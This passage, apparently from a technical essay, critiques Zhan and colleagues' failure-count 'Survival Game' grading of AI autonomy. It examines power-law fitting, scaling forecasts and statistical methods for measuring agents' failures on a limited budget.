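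Which grade is right depends on how many possible answers there are. If there are 1,000, a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average does no better than random guessing with repeats, so it has shown no ability. If there are 10³⁰ possible programs and only one is correct, the same success rate is extraordinary. The Infinity Assumption handles both cases well. In the first, the failure count qualifies as infinite because it is about as large as the number of attempts needed to try every answer, while in the second it is tiny by comparison. But to apply the assumption, an evaluator needs to know the size of the answer space and decide what "much smaller" means, and the slope helps with neither. A user who has to read every answer would also hardly call a system autonomous if it failed 999 times on average, however many possibilities it had ruled out.

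Impossible tasks cause the opposite disagreement. Consider a system that has a 50% chance of success per attempt on 99% of tasks and no chance on the other 1%. Its mean failure count is infinite, like agent C's, which puts it at the Limited Level. But the probability of exactly x failures halves with each additional failure, so it soon falls faster than any power of x, and the slope puts the system at the Autonomous Level. The impossible tasks do not appear on the plot because their failure counts never end.

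Zhan and colleagues can answer that no task in their framework is strictly impossible, since a system could always enumerate every answer. The hopeless 1% would then appear as a cluster of enormous counts at the far right of the plot. This is a good answer if someone examines that part of the plot, but when they fit slopes for their language forecasts, they use only counts from 10 to 100, because the curve bends below that range and the points scatter above it. An evaluator could also exclude hopeless tasks from the grade and report how many there were, but this would require a rule for giving up on a task.

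Setting hopeless tasks aside would also help with faulty benchmarks. As the levels are defined, a single question with a wrong answer in its key could put every competent system in the lowest level.

### Does a finite variance make supervision unnecessary?

The argument for letting an Autonomous system work alone is that it can find solutions in a manageable number of attempts, and that this number doesn't vary wildly. A system at the Capable Level needs a finite number of attempts on average, but it may occasionally need vastly more than usual, so Zhan and colleagues consider it too risky to leave unattended.

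A failure count leaves out how much harm each failure does, as the example of autonomous driving showed. In the room, a wrong answer eliminates exactly one member and can't hurt the others. But suppose a trading system makes the right trade on 99% of attempts, so it fails about 0.01 times per task, with a very small variance. If each bad trade loses a million dollars, the system loses about $10,000 per task. A theorem prover that fails four times per task, at a cent per attempt, loses four cents. Both systems are at the Autonomous Level, and the trading system has by far the lower failure count.

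The failure count is arguably meant to give only the number of failures, which users can multiply by the loss from each. This works when all failures are about equally bad, and it makes the finite mean useful, because without one the expected loss would be infinite. It doesn't work when one failure in a million can ruin the user, since a finite variance limits how much the number of failures varies but not how bad any of them can be.

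In the Survival Game, the system also learns whether each answer is right without having to check it itself. A system working alone needs some way to find out when an answer is wrong, and if a person tells it, that person is supervising it. Software can check answers in theorem proving and some programming, so in those fields it is fairly convincing that a system at the Autonomous Level could work alone. But a system that reached the Autonomous Level at drafting legal opinions would still need a lawyer to tell it which draft to file.

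Zhan and colleagues also connect the levels to training. An Autonomous system could learn from its own correct answers, much as in reinforcement learning, where a system is rewarded for successful attempts. They argue that reinforcement learning is infeasible at the Limited Level because finding a correct answer takes infinitely many attempts on average. This seems too strong, because a system in training doesn't have to solve every problem it meets. Meir and colleagues showed that a system that moves on after a failure needs only 1/pass@1 attempts per solved problem as long as new problems keep arriving, even if its mean failure count is infinite. A Limited system can therefore collect plenty of correct answers to train on, though mostly to problems it finds easy, so the hardest problems may remain out of reach.

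### How objective is the grade?

Zhan and colleagues call their test objective because it can grade a human, an animal or a machine by the same rule, doesn't prescribe any particular task, and has no hyperparameters. The thresholds of 2 and 3 follow from the mathematics, but only after someone chooses to require a finite mean and variance. Requiring a finite skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, would raise the threshold to 4. If the test required only a finite median, almost any system that eventually solves more than half of its tasks would pass.

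The range of counts matters even more. An example is a system with a 6% chance of success on every attempt, with its slope measured between the two ends of a range.

| Range of failure counts | Decay exponent | Level according to the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.24 | Limited |
| 10 to 100 | 2.4 | Capable |
| 100 to 1,000 | 24 | Autonomous |

The system is equally good in all three rows. A true power law has the same exponent in every range, so the grade is independent of the range chosen only to the extent that the data follow a power law. A digit reader's failure count can't exceed nine, which leaves hardly any choice of range, yet Zhan and colleagues place a simple digit classifier at the Limited Level.

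A graded score avoids the thresholds. Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, also treat intelligence as economy of search and also want a measure that works for any kind of creature. They apply it to amoebas moving towards a chemical signal and flatworms regrowing lost body parts. Their score is

$$K = \log_{10} \frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

where τ is the average cost of reaching a goal, first for a random search and then for the agent. A score of zero means that the agent does no better than chance, and each additional point means that its search is ten times cheaper. The system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success scores 0 if there are 1,000 possible answers and 27 if there are 10³⁰, so K separates the two cases that the slope confuses. On ten digits no system can score above 1, because random guessing needs only ten attempts on average.

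So K uses blind enumeration as a baseline, while the Survival Game uses it as a stand-in for infinity. Using it as a baseline seems better to the extent that anyone can calculate it. Chis Ciure and Levin admit that K is only as good as its model of random search, and a random search that tries many absurd answers would make every agent look better than it is. For an open-ended task such as writing an essay, it isn't clear what the random search should be. Both K and the Survival Game are also weak on tasks that the agent can never solve, because its average number of attempts becomes infinite.

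### Chollet's account of economy in learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also values efficiency, but in learning. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its amount of experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone isn't enough, because developers can increase it by building in knowledge or adding training data. A program with every answer stored in advance would have a failure count of zero but, in Chollet's view, almost no intelligence.

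Chollet also rejects the idea of a species-neutral measure. Human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding their way in two dimensions, worse at three-dimensional puzzles and practically helpless in four dimensions. Any test has to choose a range of tasks, and Chollet argues that human tasks are the only ones researchers can currently assess meaningfully. Zhan and colleagues' position is closer to Chollet's than their claim of neutrality suggests. They agree that intelligence depends on the task, and they would expect an artificial general intelligence to reach the Autonomous Level in at least every basic human task. Humans therefore still provide the list of tasks to which their neutral grading rule is applied.

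*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, measures efficient learning by counting actions. An agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score on each level depends on the ratio of a fairly efficient human player's action count to its own. The score uses the square of that ratio, so an agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. As in the Survival Game, blind trial and error lowers the result. But the evaluators stop an agent after five times the typical human number of actions and score the unfinished level as zero, which limits the effect of a level the agent can't finish. In a game with five levels, an agent that fails only the last one can still score up to 66.7%.

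Both tests count only what happens outside the system. *ARC-AGI-3* does not count reasoning steps or retries within the model, so an agent that considers and rejects a thousand plans before making one move has used one action. An agent in the Survival Game could likewise reject many candidate answers before submitting one. Leaving out this internal work is reasonable where mistakes do serious harm and thinking takes few resources, but a low count may come from a great deal of hidden trial and error.

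The two tests differ more in how they deal with earlier learning. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps most of its games private and makes them different from the public ones, so that a model can't easily prepare for them. The Survival Game has no such control built in. Zhan and colleagues argue that memorising answers won't help much, because a small change to a question can change its answer completely. For example, one detail of a killing can turn murder into manslaughter. Their argument only works if the variants in the test are new to the system.

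## Can failure counts predict how large a model must be?

In early 2025, Zhan and colleagues placed the language models they tested at the Limited Level, though some came close to the Capable Level in coding and competition mathematics. They estimated that a model would need 10²⁶ parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training, to reach the Autonomous Level on general text. They expected hardware to take about 70 years to support a model of that size.

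### From a slope to seventy years

In these language tests, the model doesn't make repeated attempts. It ranks every possible next word in a text, and its failure count is the number of words that it ranks above the one a human wrote. Zhan and colleagues plot how often each count occurs, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and fit a straight line to the counts from 10 to 100. The steepness of the line is the decay exponent α. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is very close to 1.

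They repeat this for Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A second plot, again with two logarithmic scales, sets each model's exponent against its number of parameters N. The points lie roughly on a straight line, which means that

$$\alpha = c\,N^{s}$$

where the constants c and s differ from one kind of task to another. Extending the line to α = 3, where the Autonomous Level begins, gives the required size.

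To turn sizes into dates, Zhan and colleagues take 10¹² parameters as the largest model that anyone could train at the time. They assume that chip performance doubles every 18 months, as in Moore's Law, and that the affordable model size doubles with it. The waiting time in years is then

$$1.5 \times \log_2 \frac{N}{10^{12}}$$

| Kind of task | Parameters needed | Doublings from 10¹² | Years by the formula | Years in the paper |
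|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics, law, coding | 10¹⁸ | 19.9 | 30 | about 30 |
| knowledge questions, patents, medical and academic papers | 10²¹ | 29.9 | 45 | about 40 |
| general web text | 10²⁶ | 46.5 | 70 | 70 |

The arithmetic is correct, apart from some generous rounding in the middle row, but the assumptions behind it are less reliable. Companies can buy more chips as well as better ones, which would shorten the wait. But larger models usually train on more data. If the data grew in proportion to the parameters, the computation would grow with the square of the model's size, and the wait would be 140 years at the same rate of progress in chips. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model needs more data and better training techniques, but their dates don't account for either.

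They also compare the model's 10²⁶ parameters with the roughly 10²¹ neurons in all human brains combined, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. But a parameter is more like a synapse, a connection between neurons, and each brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. The model would therefore have at most about 100 times as many parameters as all human brains have synapses.

### Is it a power law?

Every step after the first depends on an exponent measured between 10 and 100 failures. But whether the mean and variance are finite depends on the largest counts, which the fit excludes. If an exponent of 1.7 held for every count from 10 to 100,000, the counts between 10 and 100 would supply about 7% of that range's contribution to the mean, and about 0.01% of its contribution to the mean of X², on which the variance depends.

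Leaving out the tail could mislead, because the straight line may not continue through it. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) warn against assuming that it does. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve) and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on a log-log plot. A high R² doesn't rule out a log-normal either, because a log-normal can stay close to a power law over many orders of magnitude, and the range from 10 to 100 covers only one.

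The difference can change a system's grade. Suppose failure counts follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 in the natural logarithm. The slope steepens slowly, from an exponent of about 1.3 at 10 failures to 1.5 at 100 and 2.0 at 10,000. A straight line fitted between 10 and 100 gives an exponent of about 1.4 with an R² of about 0.999, which puts the system well within the Limited Level. Yet the mean is 90 and the variance is finite, so by definition the system is at the Autonomous Level. The real counts may not be log-normal, but an R² close to 1 can't rule out a log-normal distribution.

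Clauset and colleagues recommend a stricter procedure. An analyst first finds the smallest value, x_min, above which a power law matches the data best, and then estimates the exponent from all n values above it. For whole numbers, a good approximation when x_min is at least about 6 is

$$\hat{\alpha} \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{x_i}{x_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

The analyst then generates artificial data sets from the fitted power law and rejects the law if 10% or fewer of them fit a power law as badly as the real data do. If the power law passes, the analyst still has to compare its fit with that of alternatives such as the log-normal.

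The estimated exponent can depend heavily on the fitting method. In a test on 10,000 artificial whole numbers with a true exponent of 2.5, fitting a straight line to the histogram gave 1.5, while the recommended method gave 2.49. In the Survival Game, an error of that size would move a system from the Capable to the Limited Level. Zhan and colleagues probably avoid most of this error because much of it comes from the sparse, noisy end of the histogram, which they cut off at 100. As a result, their exponent describes the middle of the distribution but provides little information about its tail.

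The slope between 10 and 100 may be good enough for comparing two models on the same text. A steeper slope means that large counts become rare faster within that range, whether or not the distribution is a power law. But the exponent thresholds of 2 and 3 are meaningful only if the power law continues beyond that range, and so the forecast, which predicts when the exponent will reach 3, depends on this too.

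### Extending the line by fifteen orders of magnitude

The largest Qwen2.5 model in the fit has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, a range of about two orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from the largest model to 10²⁶ parameters covers another 15 orders of magnitude, seven times the range of the fitted data.

A small error in the slope therefore produces a very large error in the predicted model size. Suppose the 72-billion-parameter model has an exponent of 1.5 on general text. To reach 3 at 10²⁶ parameters, the exponent has to rise by 4.7% with each tenfold increase in size. If the true slope s were 20% steeper, the model would need about 3 × 10²³ parameters, and if it were 20% shallower, about 6 × 10²⁹. The waiting time would be 57 years with the steeper slope and 89 years with the shallower one.

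The line may not be straight either. Zhan and colleagues report that the points stay closest to it for coding and knowledge questions. For other tasks the curve bends downwards as models get larger, and they say that if this continued, a straight line would seriously overestimate how well larger models perform. They extend the straight line anyway, on the optimistic view that current data and training techniques hold back the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, and that future research could bring large models back up to the line.

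If the bend is real, the 10²⁶ estimate is too low, and the exponent might never reach 3. The exponent may have a ceiling on general text because even a larger model can't always predict which word a writer chose. After "She opened the", for example, the next word could be "door", "letter" or many others.

The forecast is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats size as the only way to improve a model. Zhan and colleagues compare a dozen model families, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and observe that newer models tend to do better. They take this as a reason to trust the line, since future improvements might cancel out the bend. But better training could also raise the whole line. In the example above, raising every exponent by 10% would cut the required size by a factor of about 120.

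Some improvements don't involve the ranking of the next word. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and a coding agent runs its program and reads the error messages. Either method can get the right result from a model that often ranks the right word badly, without adding parameters.

### Sandpiles and mixed difficulty

Zhan and colleagues also propose a cause for the power law, taken from the physics of *self-organised criticality*. The standard example is a simulated sandpile, in which a program drops grains one at a time onto random sites of a grid. On a two-dimensional grid, a site that reaches four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge leave the grid. In D dimensions, each site has 2D neighbours and topples at 2D grains. *The Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld sandpile model around the upper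 critical dimension* (Lübeck and Usadel, 1997) studies the sandpile in up to six dimensions.

Eventually the pile reaches a state in which adding one more grain may do nothing or may start an avalanche across the whole grid. Avalanche sizes follow a power law. The state is called "self-organised" because the pile reaches it without anyone tuning it.

In the analogy, each site is a concept, changing a detail of a question adds a grain, and the size of the avalanche is how much the correct answer changes. Zhan and colleagues suppose that an AI system recalls the answer to a similar question and searches outwards from it, so its failure count grows with the distance between the two answers. A system that understood the task would work out the new answer directly. They compare a larger model to a pile in more dimensions, where extra connections let the pile settle faster and the exponent is higher.

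This last comparison undermines the forecast. Lübeck and Usadel found exponents for avalanche size of about 1.29 in two dimensions, 1.33 in three, and 1.5 in four, five and six. According to *Sandpile models* (2014), such exponents stop changing above a critical dimension, which physicists conjecture to be four. Simulations in *Mean-field behavior of the sandpile model below the upper critical dimension* suggest that the critical dimension is at least five, but the exponent would still level off at 1.5, only in a higher dimension.

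If larger models were like sandpiles in more dimensions, their exponents could never exceed 1.5. No model would reach even the Capable Level, and extending a straight line to 3 would make no sense. The sandpile range also doesn't match the paper's other results, which include exponents of around 1.7 for some image models and below 1 for recommendation systems. Zhan and colleagues could reply that the sandpile only illustrates the mechanism, so its numbers needn't match. The main evidence for the analogy would then be that both systems produce something like a power law, as do many processes unrelated to sandpiles.

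Variation in difficulty could be a simpler explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to explain the power laws in repeated attempts. Their proof doesn't cover word rankings, but the same reasoning should apply if some words are much harder to predict than others.

Researchers could test this by using a second model to group words by how predictable they are. If the counts fall off exponentially within each group and follow a power law only when the groups are combined, mixed difficulty is enough to explain the power law without a sandpile model. If the power law persists within each group, mixed difficulty does not fully explain it.

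The choice between the explanations matters because Zhan and colleagues treat the power law as a sign that AI systems imitate without understanding. If the power law comes from mixed difficulty, it isn't evidence of that. People guessing the next word of a stranger's article would presumably also produce a long tail of bad guesses, even though they understand English.

### The forecast and the mathematics of 2026

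AI systems would reach the Autonomous Level in mathematics and coding in about 2055, according to the forecast. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Constantin reports in *OpenAI maths release* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

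According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three papers that had no Lean code. Seven mathematicians responded to the release in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), writing that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems in both ordinary mathematical language and formal code.

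In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code long.

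Mathematicians used a program called con-leche to check it, as Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Claude had written con-leche too, and had proved that its logic is consistent. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Breitner heavily supervised this work, so it shows progress in AI coding, but not that a model could have done the job alone.

The OpenAI papers are the better test of the forecast because the model had little help. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, but it can't plausibly be near 10¹⁸ parameters. At the four bytes per parameter implied by the paper's hardware estimate, just loading a model that large would take 50 million Nvidia H100 processors, costing $1.5 trillion. Anyone who took the forecast to mean that unaided success in mathematics was decades away was wrong. The same is true of coding, where the best agents now fix more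 than 96% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt, though some of that score may come from familiarity with the test.

Zhan and colleagues could still defend placing the model at the Limited Level. The 722 papers fall into 372 families of results, or about one family for every eleven problems. If the model would never solve some of the remaining problems, its mean failure count is infinite, which puts it at that level. That position is consistent, but it gives up much of what the level was supposed to mean. Their paper describes systems at this level as comparable to brute-force enumeration, and blind enumeration would never produce hundreds of new mathematical results in three hours each. The withdrawn papers do support their more modest point that someone has to check the output when software doesn't.

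None of this tests the narrower prediction about word rankings, because a model can prove a theorem in its own way while giving a low rank to the next word of a human's proof. If newer models still have exponents below 2 on mathematical text, the exponent is a poor guide to whether a system can do mathematics alone. If they have passed 3 with far fewer than 10¹⁸ parameters, the scaling line was wrong. Researchers can measure the exponent on models with downloadable weights, where they can see the full ranking of possible next words. The figure of 10²⁶ for general text is also untested, since the ability to prove theorems is little evidence of the ability to predict web pages.

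### When is reinforcement learning affordable?

Zhan and colleagues also use the exponent to explain where reinforcement learning has worked. They equate the resources it needs with the failure count, so they consider it infeasible at the Limited Level. They attribute the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, to the fact that models were already approaching the Capable Level in mathematics and coding. They expect writing, where exponents were much lower, to remain difficult.

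Zhan and colleagues describe a way to avoid an infinite mean failure count when they discuss hard negative sampling, which trains a model on only its k worst mistakes. They interpret this as replacing the failure count X with the smaller of X and k, which has a finite mean at every level. A trainer can do the same in reinforcement learning by setting a fixed limit on attempts at each problem.

A model whose success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 has a pass rate of 10% and a decay exponent of 1.1, which is far inside the Limited Level. If every problem gets 16 attempts, the trainer needs a finite number of attempts per correct answer, ten on average. However, about 71% of the problems produce no correct answer, and the model learns little from those.

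The claim is partly right, because training on right-or-wrong rewards takes a lot of compute when success is rare. But the amount of compute depends on how often attempts succeed, and it doesn't change abruptly at an exponent of 2. Agent C has an infinite mean failure count, yet its 99% pass rate means that it would supply correct answers with very little compute wasted on failed attempts.

The paper's exponents also measure the wrong thing for this purpose. For competition problems, they describe how well a model predicts a human's solution word by word, whereas a trainer can reward a correct final answer however the model reached it. By the word-ranking measure, models were far from the Capable Level on primary-school arithmetic problems and close to it on competition mathematics. If this measure were the right guide, reinforcement learning would be less feasible on the easier problems.

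Another explanation for DeepSeek-R1's success is that software can check answers in mathematics and coding. Nobody has an equally clear test for a good essay, but OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning in 2022 to improve its chat models' writing, with rewards based on human preferences. These rewards score every answer on a scale, so the model learns from mediocre attempts as well as perfect ones, and the number of failures before the first success no longer determines how much training it needs.

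Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one model on several tasks that all have automatic checkers but have different exponents. If Zhan and colleagues are right, the compute needed for training should drop sharply as the exponent approaches 2. If the pass rate matters instead, two tasks with equal pass rates should need about the same compute per correct answer, even when one has an exponent of 1.5 and the other 2.5.

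## How can real failure counts be measured on a limited budget?

A language model can rank every possible next word in one step, which let Zhan and colleagues collect many counts for their language tests. Counting real failures requires running each attempt in full, and one attempt by a coding agent may take an hour and cost several dollars. The hardest tasks have the largest counts, so an evaluator is most likely to run out of money on these tasks before the agent succeeds.

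### A fixed number of attempts or sampling until success

The usual design gives every task the same number of attempts. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane explained the weakness of fixed samples in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945). Someone who counts 1,000 blood cells might find that a common type makes up 20% of them, with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is more precise than most purposes need. A rare type might come out at 1% with a standard error of 0.31 points, which hardly rules out 2%. To choose the right sample size, you already have to know roughly how common the cell is.

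Haldane's solution, now called inverse sampling, was to keep counting cells until he had found a chosen number m of the wanted kind. If that takes n cells in total, then (m − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the wanted cells' share, meaning it is right on average. Haldane proved this in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945). The review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) covers confidence intervals for this kind of sampling.

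Measuring a failure count is inverse sampling with m = 1. Haldane's formula is useless here because its numerator is zero, so a single failure count gives a poor estimate of a task's success probability p. But the count is an unbiased estimate of the task's mean failure count, (1 − p)/p, and averaging the counts over many tasks reduces the noise.

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, sampling until it succeeds takes 1/p attempts on average, so harder tasks get more attempts. *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) recommends the method for fitting models of human behaviour for this reason. Suppose a benchmark has 90 tasks with p = 0.5 and ten with p = 0.01. Sampling until success takes about 1,180 attempts, 1,000 of them on the ten hard tasks. Giving every task 100 attempts takes 10,000,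 and each hard task still has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved.

Sampling until success never ends on an impossible task, so a practical design stops at the first success or after a fixed number of failures.

### Getting more from a fixed number of attempts

An evaluator who can afford n attempts on every task, without stopping at the first success, can use all of them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made 200 attempts per programming problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100. If c of the n attempts succeed, their estimate for that problem is

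$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 78%. A simpler method, estimating p as 0.2 and calculating 1 − 0.8⁵, gives 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Its results are too low on average, because underestimating p raises (1 − p)^k by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

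The same data give a failure count. Adding up the chance that k randomly picked attempts all fail, for k from 1 to n, gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n-c}{c+1}$$

If a task is attempted n times with c successes, (n − c)/(c + 1) is an unbiased estimate of its mean failure count, with every count above n treated as n. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate is 8/3, or about 2.7 failures. It is less noisy than the number of failures before the first success, because it averages that number over every order in which the ten results could have come.

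Estimates of pass@k become noisier as k approaches n, the number of attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the exact distribution of the estimate for any k, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* gives simple formulas for the two ends of the range of k. For a task with a success probability of 0.05 per attempt and 20 attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.05 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@20. The second figure is large because an estimate of pass@20 from 20 attempts can only be 0 or 1. Averaging over tasks reduces the noise, but an evaluator interested in pass@20 should still make more than 20 attempts per task if possible.

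### Ten tasks, two of them unfinished

Tasks often end up with different numbers of attempts. Suppose an agent works on ten tasks and solves eight of them, after 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6 failures. The evaluator abandons one of the other two after 3 failures and the other after 8.

Averaging over the eight solved tasks gives 14/8 = 1.75 failures per task. This is too low because it leaves out the two unsolved tasks, on which the agent had already failed 3 and 8 times. The Kaplan–Meier method includes each unsolved task up to the point where the agent stopped working on it.

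| Attempt | Tasks attempted | Solved | Share that stays unsolved | Estimated share unsolved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7/10 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3/3 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.267 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2/2 | 0.267 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.133 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1/1 | 0.133 |

Each number in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the fraction in its own row. Between attempts 3 and 4, the number of tasks falls from five to three because the agent solves one and the evaluator abandons another. After eight attempts, an estimated 13% of tasks remain unsolved. The last column adds up to 2.8, which is the mean failure count capped at 8.

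A simpler calculation also gives 2.8. Three tasks continued past the third attempt, with counts of 4, 6 and at least 8 (capped at 8). The method in effect gives the task abandoned after 3 attempts the average of those three counts, which is 6, so the result is (14 + 8 + 6)/10 = 2.8.

This is reasonable only if the evaluator did not abandon the task because it looked hopeless. Stopping at a number of attempts fixed in advance meets that condition. If the task really was hopeless, its capped count is 8, the mean is 3.0 and the unsolved share is 20%. If the very next attempt would have solved it, the mean is 2.5 and the unsolved share is 10%. These limits hold whatever the reason for stopping, and an evaluator can report them when few tasks were abandoned.

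Ten tasks are also too few for a precise answer. The last two rows of the table are based on two tasks and one task, respectively, and Greenwood's formula, the usual method, gives the 13% estimate a standard error of 12 percentage points.

### No budget can show that the mean is finite

The cap matters because nobody knows what would have happened after the eighth attempt on the remaining task. The agent may have a tiny chance of solving it, or no chance, in which case the mean would be infinite. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare this to losing the first 100 bets on a slot machine. The chance of winning is probably below 1%, but you can't tell from the losses whether it is 0.1%, 0.01% or zero.

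If an agent fails all n attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on p, its chance of success per attempt, is about 3/n. The lower limit stays at zero until the agent succeeds.

If the agent solves every task at least once, every p is above zero and the mean failure count over those particular tasks is finite. But an evaluator usually wants to know about the kind of task the benchmark samples, and other tasks of that kind may be much harder. Singh and Singh prove that even an unlimited number of tasks cannot settle whether the mean for that kind of task is finite if each task gets the same fixed number of attempts. They compare two agents. The first is agent B from the earlier example, whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and whose mean failure count is infinite. The second faces tasks with only a limited set of difficulty levels, none of them impossible, so its mean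 is finite. Yet with 64 attempts per task, both agents produce exactly the same distribution of successes. A similar agent with a finite mean can be found to match B for any fixed number of attempts.

Real attempts can't determine an agent's level in the Survival Game without an assumption about the tasks that remain unsolved. They also can't show that the mean failure count is infinite, since the agent may solve those tasks given more time.

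### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

An evaluator may still need to forecast, for example, how often an attacker with 1,000 tries would get past a model's safeguards. The simplest method is to draw a straight line through the measured pass@k values on logarithmic scales and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* lists several problems with this method. The points come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent. They also differ in precision, and a power law may hold only for values of k larger than any the evaluator has measured. Some of the extended lines predicted pass rates above 100%.

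The paper's own method fits a Beta distribution of success probabilities directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task. It concentrates on the hardest tasks by giving each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. In tests on maths problems, programming problems and harmful requests, its forecasts came closest to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem.

These forecasts still depend on the Beta assumption, and Singh and Singh measured how much. They used a record of 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-70B at each of 128 maths problems to work out what could be inferred from fewer attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, even with enough problems to remove ordinary sampling noise, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to between 3.1% and 3.2%. A moderate increase in attempts per task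 can therefore help a great deal, although how much depends on how difficulty varies in the benchmark.

The Beta method forecast 4.3% for the same problems using data equivalent to 64 attempts, compared with an estimated true value of about 3.0%. On the grade-school problems from GSM8K, it forecast 0.001%, but the true value was about 0.2%. A smooth Beta distribution can't represent a benchmark with one very hard problem and 126 easy ones.

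### What to report instead

For the ten tasks, an evaluator could report a mean of 2.8 failures, with each task's count capped at eight, a median of one failure, and an unsolved share of 13% after eight attempts. A fair comparison between agents requires the same cap. Quantiles are useful because they don't depend on how far an agent is from solving the hardest tasks. Here the 80th percentile is six failures, but the 90th lies beyond the data, so the evaluator can report only that it is at least eight.

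Statisticians call the capped mean the *restricted mean survival time*. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses it to measure how many steps an agent takes before ending its episode. More than four in five episodes reached the 20-step limit, so an uncapped mean could not have been calculated.

Comparing agents at a single cap can hide a change in their ranking, as with agents C and D, whose order reverses at 400 failures. Plotting the unsolved share against the number of attempts shows where the ranking changes. Singh and Singh also recommend keeping direct estimates, which stop at the number of attempts made, separate from forecasts that depend on a model.

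Another option is to average on a logarithmic scale. Van Opheusden and colleagues replace a count of X failures with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/X, which on average equals −ln p for a task with success probability p. A task still unsolved after 100 attempts then adds 5.2 to the total instead of 100, and one unsolved after 10,000 adds 9.8 instead of 10,000. Agent B scores 1 on this scale. An impossible task still raises the average without limit as the cap rises, but so slowly that the choice of cap matters much less.

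### When one attempt affects the next

Chen and colleagues' formula treats all n attempts as independent draws, so their order doesn't matter. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases as n, because running many tests on one program still counts as one attempt.

Even separate attempts can have correlated results. Suppose an agent has a 50% pass rate, but each new attempt has an 80% chance of repeating the previous result and otherwise passes or fails with equal probability. The pass rate stays at 50%, but the mean failure count rises from 1 to 5 because a first failure tends to be followed by many more.

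The evaluator can partly control how varied the attempts are by setting the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more or less random. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for the highest pass@1 may therefore record more failures than necessary on hard tasks.

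An agent that nearly always solves a task will produce similar results even if its attempts are independent, so similar results alone are not a sign of dependence. Zhao therefore assumes only that attempts are independent given the task. One check on this is to compare each task's actual number of failures before the first success with (n − c)/(c + 1), where n is the number of attempts and c is the number of successes. If the order of the results is random, the two should agree on average. If the actual counts are higher, either the successes are clustered or the agent does better on later attempts.

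An agent that reads its earlier failures should do better on later attempts. Suppose its chance of success starts at 10% and rises by ten points after each failure. It will fail 2.7 times on average before succeeding, compared with 9 times for an agent that starts from scratch each time and always has a 10% chance. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* excludes cases where earlier failures inform later attempts, including agents that repair code using error messages and attackers who adapt their prompts.

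The Kaplan–Meier method does not assume a constant chance of success, so it still works if the evaluator keeps the attempts in their original order. But the result depends on both the agent and the feedback it gets, so a report should state what the agent could see between attempts. Detailed test results may help it far more than a message saying only that it failed.

### Wrong answers that pass

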